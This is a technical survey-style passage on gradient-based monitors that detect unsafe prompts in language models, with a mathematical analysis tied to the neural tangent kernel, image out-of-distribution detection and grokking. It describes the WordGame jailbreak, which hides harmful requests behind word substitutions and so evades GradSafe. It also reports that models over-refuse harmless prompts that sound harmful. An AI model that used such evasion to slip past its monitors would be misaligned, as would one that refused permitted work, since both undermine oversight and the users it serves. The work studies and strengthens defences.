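The sum gives a gradient monitor a summary of the whole prompt that gives more weight to positions that affect the reply more. A last-token probe does not have this summary directly, and a probe that averages activations over all tokens weights them equally. The error weighting is a plausible advantage of gradients, but a comparison with a last-token probe alone would not show whether it is responsible for a difference in performance, because the two methods also differ in which tokens the classifier uses.

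### Which Jacobians match the activations

Removing the output error leaves the Jacobian, whose inner products form the eNTK. For the matrix that produces the logits, the derivative of logit i with respect to a weight in row i is the corresponding entry of the final activation r(x), and the derivatives for all other rows are zero. Lin derives the resulting kernel:

K_{ii′}(x, x′) = r(x)·r(x′) if i = i′, and 0 otherwise.

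For any one logit, the kernel over a dataset is the Gram matrix of the final activations, the table of their dot products. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) gives the same derivative in general form as φ(x)ᵀ ⊗ I, which contains one copy of the activation φ(x) for each output. Penalized logistic regression depends on its inputs only through their dot products, so a classifier trained on this Jacobian and a probe trained on r(x) give identical predictions.

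Lin's formulas for a transformer with one block and no normalization layers also show where a difference first appears:

- For the output matrix of the feed-forward layer, only a fixed matrix lies between the weights and the logits. The kernel for one logit is the Gram matrix of the hidden activations times a constant, so a probe on the hidden activations would again do just as well.
- For the input matrix, there is a nonlinear activation function in between. With a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the kernel is r(x)·r(x′), now for the activations entering the layer, times a weighted count of the hidden units that are active for both inputs.

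In general, a layer's Jacobian adds something to its incoming activations only if B varies between inputs, which requires a nonlinear step later in the network. In larger transformers, almost every layer meets this condition because later blocks and normalization depend on the input. Lin shows schematically that each layer's kernel is still the Gram matrix of its incoming activations times a kernel built from the downstream derivatives.

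Tomihari similarly splits the whole model's eNTK into a part from the final matrix, which depends only on final activations, and a part from all the earlier weights. Tomihari argues that the activation part distinguishes poorly between samples because the cosines between activations are so high. Indeed, if no two activations have a negative dot product, this part of a rewarded training step raises the sampled token's probability by a factor at least as large as any other token's, whatever the prompt.

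That argument is about training and does not directly apply to probes. A trained classifier can ignore a direction that all activations share and use the small differences that remain. High cosines are more of a problem for a method that only compares inputs with a reference.

### When the error should help and when it should hurt

If δ·δ′ is the same for every pair of inputs, then by the factorization the gradient kernel is a constant multiple of the activation kernel. A gradient classifier then matches a probe, provided their penalties are scaled to match.

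A linear probe on the gradient can beat one on the activations if the label depends on a combination of activation and error. In the simplest case, the activation h and the error δ are single numbers, each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, and an input is positive when they have the same sign. A classifier given only h is right half the time. A linear classifier given both h and δ can get at most three of the four combinations right. The gradient is the product δh, which equals the label (+1 or −1). Something similar might happen in a prompt monitor if the activation encodes a word such as "kill" and the error reflects whether that word matters for the reply.

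But the same product can destroy information. If h is itself the label and the sign of δ is random, the sign of δh is random too, although a probe on h would be perfect. This cannot happen in the final matrix when all prompts share a one-token reply, because the signs there are fixed, but the sizes still vary. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01 after one prompt and 0.99 after another, the "Sure" rows are −0.99h and −0.01h. The second prompt's activation appears at about a hundredth of its size, so a classifier with a penalty on large weights will make little use of it. Dividing each row by its length fixes this and recovers the activations, apart from their sign and scale.

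### A test on unfamiliar images

Researchers studying image classifiers made this argument several years before GradSafe. They were working on out-of-distribution detection, flagging inputs unlike the training data, such as a photo of a cat given to a network that reads digits. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) proposed GradNorm in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. GradNorm pairs every image with the same target, a uniform distribution over all C classes, and measures the size of the resulting gradient. The uniform target has the same role as the fixed reply in GradSafe.

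GradNorm adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries in the last layer. For an outer product this sum is itself a product:

Σᵢⱼ |δ_i h_j| = (Σⱼ |h_j|) × (Σᵢ |p_i − 1/C|).

One factor is the total size of the activation, and the other measures how far the prediction is from uniform. Familiar images tend to score higher on both. Huang and colleagues derived this split and tested each factor separately on a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a set of photos in 1,000 categories. Averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 0.747 for activation size, 0.817 for the prediction's distance from uniform and 0.863 for their product. The best competing score, energy (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits), reached 0.827.

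They presented the result as evidence that gradients are informative, but both factors are available after a forward pass. Using the gradients of all parameters lowered the AUROC to 0.811, and using only those of the first block lowered it to 0.764.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, therefore asked whether the gradient was needed. They compared GradNorm with scores that use only the output, and with products of an output score and the activation size. They also built another gradient score, ExGrad, which averages the gradient's size over labels drawn from the model's predictions. In the last layer, ExGrad is proportional to the activation size times Σ p_k(1 − p_k). The small-image column below averages six pairings of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

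| Score | AUROC, small images | AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm's output term alone | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| GradNorm (output term × activation size) | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| Energy alone | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Energy × activation size | 0.896 | 0.879 |
| ExGrad, last layer | 0.925 | 0.694 |

On ImageNet, replacing GradNorm's output term with energy gave a better detector, whose score is not the gradient of any particular function. Igoe and colleagues concluded that GradNorm works because it combines information from the activations and the output, and that anything earlier methods got from gradients could be obtained more easily in other ways. They raised the AUROC further, to 0.917, by changing how they measured activation size, but they chose that setting on the test data, so the figure is probably too high.

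On the small images, multiplying by activation size made both output scores worse. This is the noise problem again, except that here the activation was the unhelpful factor. A similar problem may partly explain ExGrad's poor result on ImageNet. Familiar images have larger activations but a smaller Σ p_k(1 − p_k), so its two factors work against each other. This can't be the whole reason, because when Igoe and colleagues reversed the output term so that both factors moved in the same direction, the product still reached only 0.748, compared with 0.799 for the output term alone.

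These experiments refute the claim that GradNorm needs gradients, but they are less informative about monitors such as GradSafe. GradNorm uses only the size of each gradient, not its direction. A classifier given all the entries δ_i h_j can use particular combinations of activation and error that a product of two sizes cannot capture.

### Gradients as features for a classifier

Gordo and colleagues tested the full direction. They also used a uniform target. They took gradients from two networks trained on ImageNet and trained classifiers to recognize 20 kinds of object in the Pascal VOC 2007 photos. The scores below are mean average precision, in percent. Average precision summarizes the precision–recall curve.

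| Features | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations entering the next-to-last matrix | 77.1 | 89.3 |
| Activations entering the last matrix | 79.4 | 89.4 |
| Both sets of activations, side by side | 79.1 | 89.5 |
| Gradient of the next-to-last matrix | 80.9 | 90.0 |
| Gradient of the last matrix | 79.7 | 88.2 |

The results for the last matrix were much as the factorization predicts. Its gradient is the incoming activation times a shifted copy of the output probabilities, and it performed as well as the activations in AlexNet but worse in VGG16. Gordo and colleagues attribute this to saturation, because the network is often so confident that its probabilities hardly vary. One matrix further down, where the error passes back through a nonlinear step, the gradient performed better than both sets of activations concatenated, so the product helped in a way that adding more features did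 not. The gain was only half a point in VGG16, the stronger network, and Gordo and colleagues suggest that gradients partly make up for weaker activations.

Mu, Liang and Li (2020), in *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*, found larger gains and connected them to the neural tangent kernel. They start with a pretrained network and fit an ordinary linear classifier to its final activations f(x). They then train a second linear model that also uses the Jacobian J(x) of that classifier's outputs with respect to the weights of the top layer or block:

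ĝ(x) = w₁ᵀf(x) + J(x)w₂.

If we read w₂ as a change in the pretrained weights, this is the first-order approximation to fine-tuning them. The features don't use the output error, so any advantage over activations comes from the Jacobian.

With the pretrained encoder of a BiGAN, an image generator trained without labels, accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 rose from 62.9% using activations to 70.5% using both activations and gradients. Fine-tuning the same layer gave 71.8%. Gains were smaller for a ResNet pretrained on labelled ImageNet photos, whose mean average precision rose from 83.6 to 85.0 on Pascal VOC and from 63.0 to 66.5 on COCO, a larger photo collection. The extra parameters alone do not explain the improvement, since CIFAR-10 accuracy was 62.8% when Mu and colleagues kept the pretrained activations but computed the Jacobian from a network with random weights.

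However, their activation baseline averages the network's final output over all positions in the image. A convolutional layer reuses its weights at every position, just as a language model does at every token, so its gradient sums over positions before that averaging. The gradient also contains the activations from the layer below. Some of the gain may therefore come from information that a probe could also get from more activations. Gordo and colleagues included the activations on both sides of a matrix, which makes their comparison stricter in this respect, and they found a smaller benefit.

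Later results are mixed. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) detects unfamiliar images using the direction of the gradient. It averages the gradients of the network's output within each class, finds the main directions spanned by these averages, and flags an image if too little of its gradient lies along them. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs are less likely to fit these directions by accident because gradients have far more dimensions than activations. GradPCA had the highest average AUROC over six benchmarks, but on CIFAR-100 with a pretrained network it scored 0.940, while a kernel method that uses only activations scored 0.954.

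Seleznova and colleagues also found that the quality of the pretrained features largely determines which kind of detector does well. Detectors based on regular structure in activations or gradients did best on networks pretrained on large general datasets, while those based on unusual outputs were more competitive on networks trained only for the task. Language models are pretrained on very broad data, which suggests that activations will be a strong baseline for them. Consistent with this, *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) found across ten language models that activations were better than gradients for detecting a concept but worse for changing the model's behaviour.

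## GradCoo, SafeQuant and Grad Detect: the effect of sign, size and fixed reply

GradSafe's cosines keep the sign of each gradient entry and its size relative to the rest of its slice, and GradSafe's usual fixed reply is "Sure". Among later detectors, GradCoo drops the signs, SafeQuant drops both signs and sizes, and two detectors from Amazon, Grad Detect and gradient-controlled decoding, add a second reply that declines the request. Comparing them gives some idea of which part of the gradient a monitor needs, but the scores for the four later detectors come from their own developers' tests, most of which change several things at once.

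### GradCoo drops the signs

Jingyuan Yang and colleagues presented GradCoo in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*. They argue that cosine similarity has a "directional bias" because two unsafe prompts may have large gradients in the same places but with opposite signs, which would make their cosine similarity low.

GradCoo uses GradSafe's four reference prompts. It averages the gradients of the two unsafe prompts, and separately those of the two safe ones. It divides each gradient by model component (attention heads and feed-forward layers, for example) instead of by row and column. Within each component, it divides the entries by their standard deviation and takes absolute values. A new prompt's gradient g_p gets the same treatment. The score for one component is

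s = s_u / (s_u + s_s), where s_u = g_p·g_u and s_s = g_p·g_s,

and g_u and g_s are the unsafe and safe references. GradCoo averages s over all components and flags the prompt if the average is above a threshold.

With the chat version of Llama-2 7B, the AUPRC was 0.789 on ToxicChat and 0.955 on XSTest, compared with 0.755 and 0.936 for GradSafe. The choice of reference prompts made little difference. Yang and colleagues tried one to six pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, with five random draws for each number of pairs. Performance on XSTest rose slightly with more pairs, and its standard deviation stayed below 1%.

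They also tested GradCoo on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B, but reported only F1 and compared it only with that of each model's own verdict ("safe" or "unsafe"). Across the three models, the verdicts scored between 61.5% and 76.0%, and GradCoo scored 11 to 33 points higher. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the gain was 11.5 points at 7 billion parameters and 14.3 at 14 billion, but was not significant at 3 billion or below. A verdict is an easy baseline to beat, since Llama-2 called most of the safe prompts in XSTest unsafe.

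### Does the ablation show that signs are harmful?

Removing the absolute values lowered the AUPRC on XSTest from 0.955 to 0.575. Removing the normalization lowered it to 0.571, and removing both gave 0.585. Random guessing would give about 0.44. Yang and colleagues conclude that both steps correct a harmful bias.

The score s stops working properly without absolute values. When all entries are positive, s lies between 0 and 1. With signed entries, s_u = 3 and s_s = −2.9 give a score of 30, and changing s_s to −3.1 gives −30, so one such component can outweigh hundreds of others in the average. When both products are negative, such as s_u = −3 and s_s = −1, the score is 0.75, the same as for 3 and 1, even though the prompt's gradient now points away from the unsafe reference.

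The ablation shows that this ratio needs positive inputs, but it doesn't show that signs are uninformative. GradSafe's signed cosines did nearly as well with the same model and reference prompts, which is direct evidence that signs can be useful. A fairer ablation would keep the signs and replace the ratio with a difference between two cosines.

The drop without normalization is also odd. Multiplying g_p by a constant multiplies s_u and s_s by the same constant, which cancels, so the size of the new prompt's gradient never affects its score. If normalization only divides by the standard deviation, it just rebalances the two stored references. This can't change how prompts rank within a single component, because s always rises with s_u/s_s. It can only change how much each component contributes to the average. It's hard to see why removing normalization would then lower AUPRC by almost 0.4,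 and numerical problems, such as rounding in products of very small numbers, may have contributed.

Absolute gradients still define a valid kernel, because |g(x)|·|g(x′)| is an inner product of two feature vectors. But this kernel is no longer the eNTK weighted by output errors. Each gradient entry is a sum over all the logits, and once the absolute value has been taken, the output error no longer factors out. For a linear layer at a single position, where the gradient is an outer product, the kernel becomes

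(|h|·|h′|)(|δ|·|δ′|).

The cosine between the absolute values of two gradients compares which inputs are large and which outputs the error affects strongly, regardless of sign. Taking absolute values also makes unrelated gradients look similar. If their entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the cosine is about 2/π, or 0.64, instead of zero. This is a good reason for GradCoo to use a safe reference as well as an unsafe one.

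GradCoo's results suggest that GradSafe's sign reversals aren't necessary for good detection on XSTest. GradCoo still keeps a little information about sign, because it averages its reference gradients before taking absolute values, so entries where the two unsafe prompts have opposite signs partly cancel.

### SafeQuant keeps only the positions of large entries

*SafeQuant* (Padakandla, Babar and colleagues, 2025) goes further and discards the values. It computes the gradient for "Sure" in the last five blocks of the model, and for each neuron it sets the 200 entries with the largest absolute values to 1 and the rest to 0. To compress the resulting matrix, it cuts it into 16 vertical strips, sorts the rows of each strip into 20 groups with k-means clustering, and keeps only each group's average. This loses the information about which row each pattern came from. A support vector machine, which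 can learn curved boundaries between classes, then labels the prompt.

Unlike GradSafe and GradCoo, SafeQuant needs a labelled training set. With Llama-2 on ToxicChat, its F1 was 0.85, against 0.71 for GradSafe. The labels alone don't explain the improvement, since GradSafe-Adapt used the same training data and reached only 0.725. SafeQuant did worse than GradSafe on XSTest, with 0.85 against 0.90.

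The largest differences were on jailbreaks, tested on Llama-3-8B. On 1,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a fifth of them used for testing, SafeQuant scored 0.85 and GradSafe 0.45. On WordGame, where each prompt hides a harmful request behind a list of word substitutions, the scores were 0.80 and 0.23. In one WordGame prompt, "temporary" stands for "weapon" and "peruse" for "assassinate", and the request is for the design of a temporary that can peruse someone. GradSafe caught only 14% of the harmful WordGame prompts, as expected if its score falls when a jailbreak gets past the model's refusal training. SafeQuant caught 78%, so the gradients still contained information that a trained classifier could use.

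That information might be superficial, because the harmful words still appear in the list of substitutions. Padakandla and colleagues did not compare SafeQuant with a text classifier or activation probe trained on the same prompts, and they also used WordGame to choose their settings. SafeQuant did generalize to new topics, with an accuracy between 86% and 97% on each of six harm categories when that category was left out of training. But the training prompts still used the WordGame template, so this does not test SafeQuant on a new kind of attack.

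As a control, Padakandla and colleagues kept the actual values of 200 randomly chosen entries per neuron. This gave an F1 of 0.76 on ToxicChat and 0.84 on WildJailbreak, compared with 0.85 on both for SafeQuant. The control differs from SafeQuant in both which entries it uses and what it keeps of each, so it can't isolate the effect of size, but the near tie on WildJailbreak suggests that the useful signal is spread widely over the gradient.

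### How the fixed reply enters the gradient

For a reply consisting of a single token r, the gradient splits into two terms:

g_r(x) = J(x)ᵀp(x) − J_r(x),

where J_r is the row of the Jacobian for that token's logit. The first term is the same for every reply. Only the second changes.

The two terms nearly cancel when the reply is already likely under the model, which may be why "I" worked poorly in GradSafe. Replies that are unlikely after a harmful prompt avoid this problem. Yang and colleagues tried six such replies with GradCoo, from "Yes" to "Sure, I would be delighted to assist you", and the AUPRC on XSTest stayed between 0.940 and 0.960. All six were affirmative, so the results give little evidence of how refusals or neutral replies would perform.

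A refusal as the fixed reply changes the output error in a different way. Take again a vocabulary of "Sure", "I" and "Sorry", with probabilities of (0.01, 0.90, 0.09) after a harmful prompt and (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) after a safe one. With "Sorry" as the reply, the output errors are

harmful: e = (0.01, 0.90, −0.91), with length 1.28

safe: e = (0.70, 0.20, −0.90), with length 1.16

With "Sure", the lengths of the errors differed by a factor of 3.6, while their cosine was 0.97. With "Sorry", the lengths were similar, but the cosine was only 0.68. The refusing reply therefore puts information about refusal in the error's direction, which cosine scoring can use, instead of its length. In practice the Jacobian matters too, and GradSafe did slightly worse with "I'm Sorry" than with "Sure".

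### Grad Detect predicts wrong answers and abstentions

*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses the replies "Sure" and "Unfortunately" to predict whether the model will answer a factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly or decline to answer. For each outcome, it averages the gradients of questions labelled with that outcome. It then computes the cosine between a new question's gradient and each average, using one matrix from each feed-forward layer, and trains a small transformer on these cosines.

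Across eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions, the classifier distinguished answers from abstentions with 94% to 99% accuracy, and correct from incorrect answers with 71% to 78%. The classes were balanced, so guessing would give 50%. A simpler method might also detect abstentions well, because a model that is about to decline should give words like "Unfortunately" a higher probability, which can be read after a forward pass. However, Kamat and colleagues compared Grad Detect with simpler methods only on correctness.

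On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, Grad Detect had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for a method that samples ten answers and measures their disagreement, 0.78 for the model's confidence and 0.76 for an activation probe. But the probe used only the last layer, while Grad Detect used every layer, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from gradients or from the additional layers.

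Kamat and colleagues also trained classifiers on all twelve combinations of reference outcome, reference reply and reply for the new question. Accuracy varied by less than 2 points, and they conclude that the signal does not depend on the reply. The shared term Jᵀp may explain this. Another possible explanation is that a trained classifier can learn what any cosine value indicates, including a negative one, whereas GradSafe-Zero always treats a higher cosine as more dangerous. Grad Detect's robustness to the choice of reply therefore doesn't extend to detectors with a fixed rule.

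### Can two replies separate refusal from topic?

Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, apply the idea to harmful prompts. They compute one GradSafe score with "Sure" and another with "Sorry", and flag a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. The model must then begin its reply to a flagged prompt with words such as "Sorry, I can't". They use ten safe and ten unsafe reference prompts.

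They report that this halves GradSafe's false positives at comparable recall, but it does so only on XSTest. The counts below are calculated from the reported precision and recall, using Chiniya and colleagues' figure of 366 toxic prompts in ToxicChat.

| Detector | XSTest: unsafe caught (of 200) | XSTest: safe flagged (of 250) | ToxicChat: toxic caught (of 366) | ToxicChat: safe flagged (of 4,717) |
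|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 190 | 32 | 243 | 79 |
| GradCoo | 185 | 23 | 285 | 114 |
| Gradient-controlled decoding | 182 | 15 | 266 | 129 |

On ToxicChat, gradient-controlled decoding caught more toxic prompts than GradSafe but raised more false alarms. GradCoo, using a single reply, caught more toxic prompts than gradient-controlled decoding and raised fewer false alarms. Chiniya and colleagues describe their figures as averages over several models, but their XSTest figures match their results for Llama-2 alone.

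If everything else stays the same, adding a second condition cannot increase the number of flagged prompts. But gradient-controlled decoding flagged 395 prompts on ToxicChat and GradSafe flagged 322, so something else must have changed, most likely the reference prompts and the thresholds. Chiniya and colleagues say they set the thresholds on the 20 reference prompts, but they also describe choosing the thresholds from precision–recall curves for the two benchmarks, which would inflate the results.

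Their examples suggest that topic still matters a lot. Both detectors flagged "How do I whittle a knife?" and a question about how the US tax authority handles fraud. GradSafe also missed some prompts that Llama-2 refuses, including one about hiding a camera in a sister's room, so its score can't measure refusal alone.

In the three-token example, the "Sorry" score would help when the model would answer a safe prompt on a dangerous topic, because the output errors point in different directions. It would not help when the model refuses a harmless prompt, because both scores could be high.

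Subtracting the two gradients would separate the parts more cleanly. For one-token replies the shared term cancels:

g_Sure(x) − g_Sorry(x) = J_Sorry(x) − J_Sure(x).

Subtracting the two replies' gradients cancels the part of the output error that depends on the prompt, so in the example the difference in output error is (−1, 0, 1) for both prompts. The result is the gradient of the refusal margin, which is the log-probability of refusing minus that of helping. This gradient describes how the weights control the choice between the two replies, whichever one the model currently prefers. With longer replies, the cancellation is exact only at the first token.

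*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to study training. It compares the gradients of two kinds of prompt in Llama-2 7B chat: harmful prompts paired with refusals, and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The gradients were more similar when the harmless prompts were also paired with refusals than when they were paired with helpful answers. The harmless prompts were the same in both cases, so the change in similarity came from the replies.

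Chen and colleagues then checked whether training on the harmful prompts would raise the refusal margin of the harmless ones. A condition that guarantees this for small steps held for 70% to 84% of the harmless prompts in three models, although the predicted changes correlated only moderately with the actual ones (0.24 to 0.37). A monitor using the difference between two replies would depend less on whether the model currently refuses, but it could still confuse harmful prompts with prompts that merely sound harmful.

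## Modular addition: kernel features forming during training

Nobody has a full list of the properties that a language model represents, so it is hard to check what a gradient monitor has picked up in one. Small networks trained on arithmetic are easier to check. Lin studies networks that learn to add integers modulo 29, a task for which researchers have worked out an algorithm, so we can check which eNTK features match the quantities in that algorithm and when those features appear during training.

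### The task and the known algorithm

To add modulo 29, add two numbers from 0 to 28 and subtract 29 if the result is 29 or more, so 20 + 15 gives 6. There are 841 possible pairs (a, b). Lin trained a network on 70% of them and tested it on the rest. The input x is a list of 58 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 marking a in the first half and a 1 marking b in the second half. The network has 512 hidden units that square their input, and 29 outputs, one for each possible answer:

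f(x) = W₂(W₁x)².

The network soon got every training pair right but still got every test pair wrong. Around epoch 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), test accuracy jumped to 100%. This late jump from memorizing to generalizing is called grokking. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) credits its discovery to Power and colleagues, who saw it in small transformers. They found that grokking needs a minimum amount of training data and comes sooner with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training.

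Gromov wrote down weights that solve the task for this kind of network. Each hidden unit has a frequency k and computes cos A + cos B, where A = 2πka/29 + φ₁, B = 2πkb/29 + φ₂, and φ₁ and φ₂ are random phases. Squaring gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The term cos(A + B) is a wave in a + b, so it depends only on the answer. The output weight for a candidate answer q is cos(2πkq/29 + φ₁ + φ₂). When the network adds up its hidden units, the waves in a + b reinforce one another if q is the right answer and cancel if it is not. The other terms keep their random phases and mostly cancel for every q, so the waves in a − b hardly affect the output, even though the hidden units compute them.

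Gromov found that trained networks come close to this solution, with some noise. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the same architecture and doubt that gradient descent finds exactly these weights.

### Two blocks of 56 eigenvectors

Lin found that the leading eigenvectors of the trained network's eNTK form two blocks of 56, each followed by a sharp drop in the eigenvalues. One block, which I will call the input block, matches waves in a alone and in b alone. The other, the sum block, matches waves in a + b and a − b.

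To measure the match, Lin compared each block with families of 28 waves, a cosine and a sine at each of 14 frequencies. The overlap is the sum of the squared inner products between the eigenvectors and the unit-length waves. It is 28 if the block contains the whole family and 0 if the two are perpendicular. The input block had an overlap of 27.54 with the waves in a, and the sum block had an overlap of 26.53 with the waves in a + b. Random vectors had an overlap of about 1.8, close to the 1.9 expected by chance (56 × 28/841).

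Single eigenvectors in the input block did not match single waves, so Lin first had to rotate the block to find the combinations that vary most smoothly as a or b increases. When several eigenvalues are nearly equal, almost any mixture of their eigenvectors is also nearly an eigenvector, so a small change in the weights can mix the eigenvectors while leaving the block as a whole nearly unchanged.

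The overlaps are also less specific to waves than they look. With 29 possible values, the 28 waves in a can build any function of a that averages to zero. An overlap near 28 therefore means that the input block contains nearly all such functions of a, and the sum block contains nearly all such functions of the correct answer. This helps a monitor because a linear classifier on the sum block could pick out, for example, all pairs whose answer is 7. It also means the result does not depend on whether Gromov's exact weights are right.

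### A stricter test in a transformer

Lin's one-layer transformer solves the task with only a few frequencies, which vary from run to run. The main run used two, so each family had four waves, and matching these is much harder than matching every function of the answer. Lin computed a separate kernel for each weight matrix. For the matrix that produces the logits, the top five eigenvectors overlapped with the sum waves by 3.97 out of 4, and the next four overlapped with the input waves by 3.92. The fifth of the top eigenvectors is probably a constant. Random controls scored between 0.10 and 0.14.

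Four more runs, stopped after 4,000 epochs, gave weaker matches. The table shows the overlap between the leading eigenvectors of the logit matrix and the sum waves.

| Test accuracy | Frequencies used | Overlap with sum waves | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3.94 of 4 | 98.5% |
| 96.9% | 4 | 6.41 of 8 | 80.1% |
| 91.9% | 3 | 4.26 of 6 | 71.0% |
| 67.0% | 4 | 4.36 of 8 | 54.5% |

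The overlap was lower in networks that had generalized less. This is expected if the kernel reflects what the network has learned, but there were only four runs.

These results provide little evidence about the advantage of gradients over activations. In the four extra runs, the leading eigenvectors matched the sum waves well only for the logit matrix and the output matrix of the feed-forward layer, and for these two matrices the kernel only compares activations. For the earlier matrices, whose kernels contain information beyond the activations, the leading eigenvectors matched the input waves.

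### Why the input block exists before training

In the squaring network, the input block is already there at random initialization, and Lin explains this with a short derivation. The derivative of output i with respect to the first-layer weight from input position m to hidden unit k is

2 W₂[i,k] (W₁x)ₖ xₘ.

Multiplying the derivatives for two inputs and summing over all the weights gives the first-layer kernel:

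K₁(x, x′) = 4 (x·x′) Σₖ W₂[i,k]² (W₁x)ₖ (W₁x′)ₖ.

The factor x·x′ contains no weights. It counts the positions in which the two pairs have the same number: 2 for identical pairs, 1 for pairs with the same a or the same b, and 0 for all others. At initialization, the remaining sum is about the same for all pairs that share one number. Shifting every a or every b by the same amount therefore leaves the kernel nearly unchanged, and waves are eigenvectors of any matrix with this symmetry.

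Averaging over the random weights also gives the size of the block. The sum over hidden units is then proportional to x·x′, so K₁ is about c(x·x′)² for some constant c. This is 4c for identical pairs, c for pairs that share only a or only b, and 0 otherwise. Take a function g(a) that sums to zero over all 29 values of a. A pair's own entry contributes 4c·g(a), the 28 other pairs with the same a contribute 28c·g(a), and the 28 other pairs with the same b contribute −c·g(a), so the eigenvalue is 31c. There are 28 independent functions of this kind for a and 28 for b, 56 in total. The constant function has eigenvalue 60c, and the remaining eigenvalues are 2c.

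The waves in a + b are in that last group, along with 756 other independent directions, so the kernel before training does not single out the correct answer.

### Why the network memorizes first

The second-layer kernel at initialization also depends, on average, only on how many numbers two pairs share. Suppose the network behaves like kernel regression with this initial kernel, and (2, 5) is a test pair. The training pairs most similar to it have a 2 in the first position or a 5 in the second. None of them has the answer 7, because changing only one number in a pair changes the sum. These examples all push the prediction towards wrong answers, which probably explains why test accuracy started at 0% rather than the 3% expected from guessing.

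Mohamadi and colleagues prove more generally that a network in the kernel regime that treats all numbers alike can't generalize on this task unless its training set contains at least a constant fraction of all pairs, however large the modulus. In their experiments, the eNTK barely changed until the network had fitted the training data, then changed drastically. Starting from smaller weights shortened the delay before generalization, and small enough weights removed it. These results support the hypothesis in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) that the network first memorizes in the kernel regime and learns features later.

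### How the sum block forms

In Lin's network, the overlap with the sum waves grows throughout training, fastest near the onset of grokking, and some of it is visible before test accuracy rises. The transformer's logit matrix shows the same pattern. In the squaring network, the sharp drop in eigenvalues that marks the end of the sum block appears at about the same time as the jump in accuracy. Lin also saw this for addition modulo 19, 23 and 31.

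But why would the kernel keep changing once every training answer is right? Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, attribute it to the error that weight decay leaves behind. A network can pick the right answer without hitting its numerical targets exactly. For squared error and a fixed kernel, the fraction of the target that stays unlearned along an eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ is

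Dλ/(Λ + Dλ),

where λ is the suitably scaled strength of weight decay and D is the power by which the outputs grow when all the weights grow together (3 for Lin's squaring network). If Dλ is 0.1c, this is 0.3% for a direction with eigenvalue 31c and 4.8% for one with eigenvalue 2c. The sum waves start in the weak group, so much more of their error remains.

That error continues to move the weights. Pracher and colleagues assume that correcting the output along a sum wave also raises the kernel's eigenvalue for that wave, which then speeds up the correction. The growth is gradual, but accuracy can jump. A prediction becomes correct only when the right answer's logit overtakes the highest wrong one, and many test pairs may reach that point together. The theory predicts a delay inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues found this scaling in an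 84 × 90 grid of small networks and in a smaller grid of transformers.

This is good evidence for the role of weight decay in their setting, but weaker evidence for the growing kernel because, as they note, linear models with fixed features can have the same scaling. Weight decay also can't be the only cause of grokking, because Gromov saw it with plain gradient descent and no regularization.

Researchers also disagree about how sharp the change is. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tracked the final activations separately from the matrix that turns them into logits. The activations improved slowly from early in training, while the logit matrix adapted faster and overfitted the training examples. They conclude that feature learning happens before grokking, but slowly. Lin's overlaps rise smoothly, which fits this account better than it fits a sudden switch.

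### A reference gradient that is too old

Suppose an operator wants to flag pairs whose answer is 7, and stores the average Jacobian row of (2, 5) and (3, 4) as a reference. The monitor is then tested on (1, 6), which it should flag, and (1, 8), which it shouldn't. Neither pair shares a number with the stored pairs, so the first-layer kernel is zero throughout training. The comparison therefore depends only on the second-layer kernel, which is the dot product of the hidden activations.

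At initialization this dot product has the same expected value for both new pairs, so the monitor can't tell them apart. With Gromov's weights and all 14 frequencies used equally, the similarity to the reference is 20.6 for (1, 6) and 13.4 for (1, 8), in arbitrary units, so a monitor built after training would work. Comparing the trained network's gradients with the reference gradient from initialization would probably fail, because it has no component that depends systematically on the answer.

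A monitor for pairs with a 2 in the first position would have worked from the start of training, because the architecture and the data already determine that feature. For language models, this suggests that an operator should recompute the reference after further training, which takes only one backward pass per stored prompt. But if the training has created a new behaviour, the stored prompts may include no examples of it.

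The by-product waves can also cause the monitor to make errors. The pair (4, 7) adds up to 11, but it has the same difference as (2, 5). Its similarity to the reference is 17.0, halfway between the other two similarities. Using more reference pairs with different differences would reduce this problem.

Lin acknowledges that this evidence is correlational. An eigenvector can match a quantity that the network computes even if that quantity has little effect on the output, and Lin did not test whether changing the weights along these directions changes the network's behaviour.

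Computing the overlaps also requires knowing the features in advance. Lin tried one way around this, starting from a random input and adjusting it to raise the score of a chosen direction. For a wave of frequency k in b, the input developed k peaks among the positions for b, so this method could have revealed the wave. But that direction came from the input block, which exists without any learning. Language models have no comparable list of known features, so Lin used grammatical labels instead of waves for Gemma-3-270M.

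## What the largest kernel directions encode: grammar in Gemma and shortcuts in other networks

Gemma-3-270M is a small Google language model with 18 blocks. Lin gave it passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and found that the eNTK eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues mostly match the grammar of the next word. But studies of other networks suggest that these eigenvectors also reflect whatever feature dominates the data, such as the background of a photo, which is a problem if a monitor is meant to detect something else.

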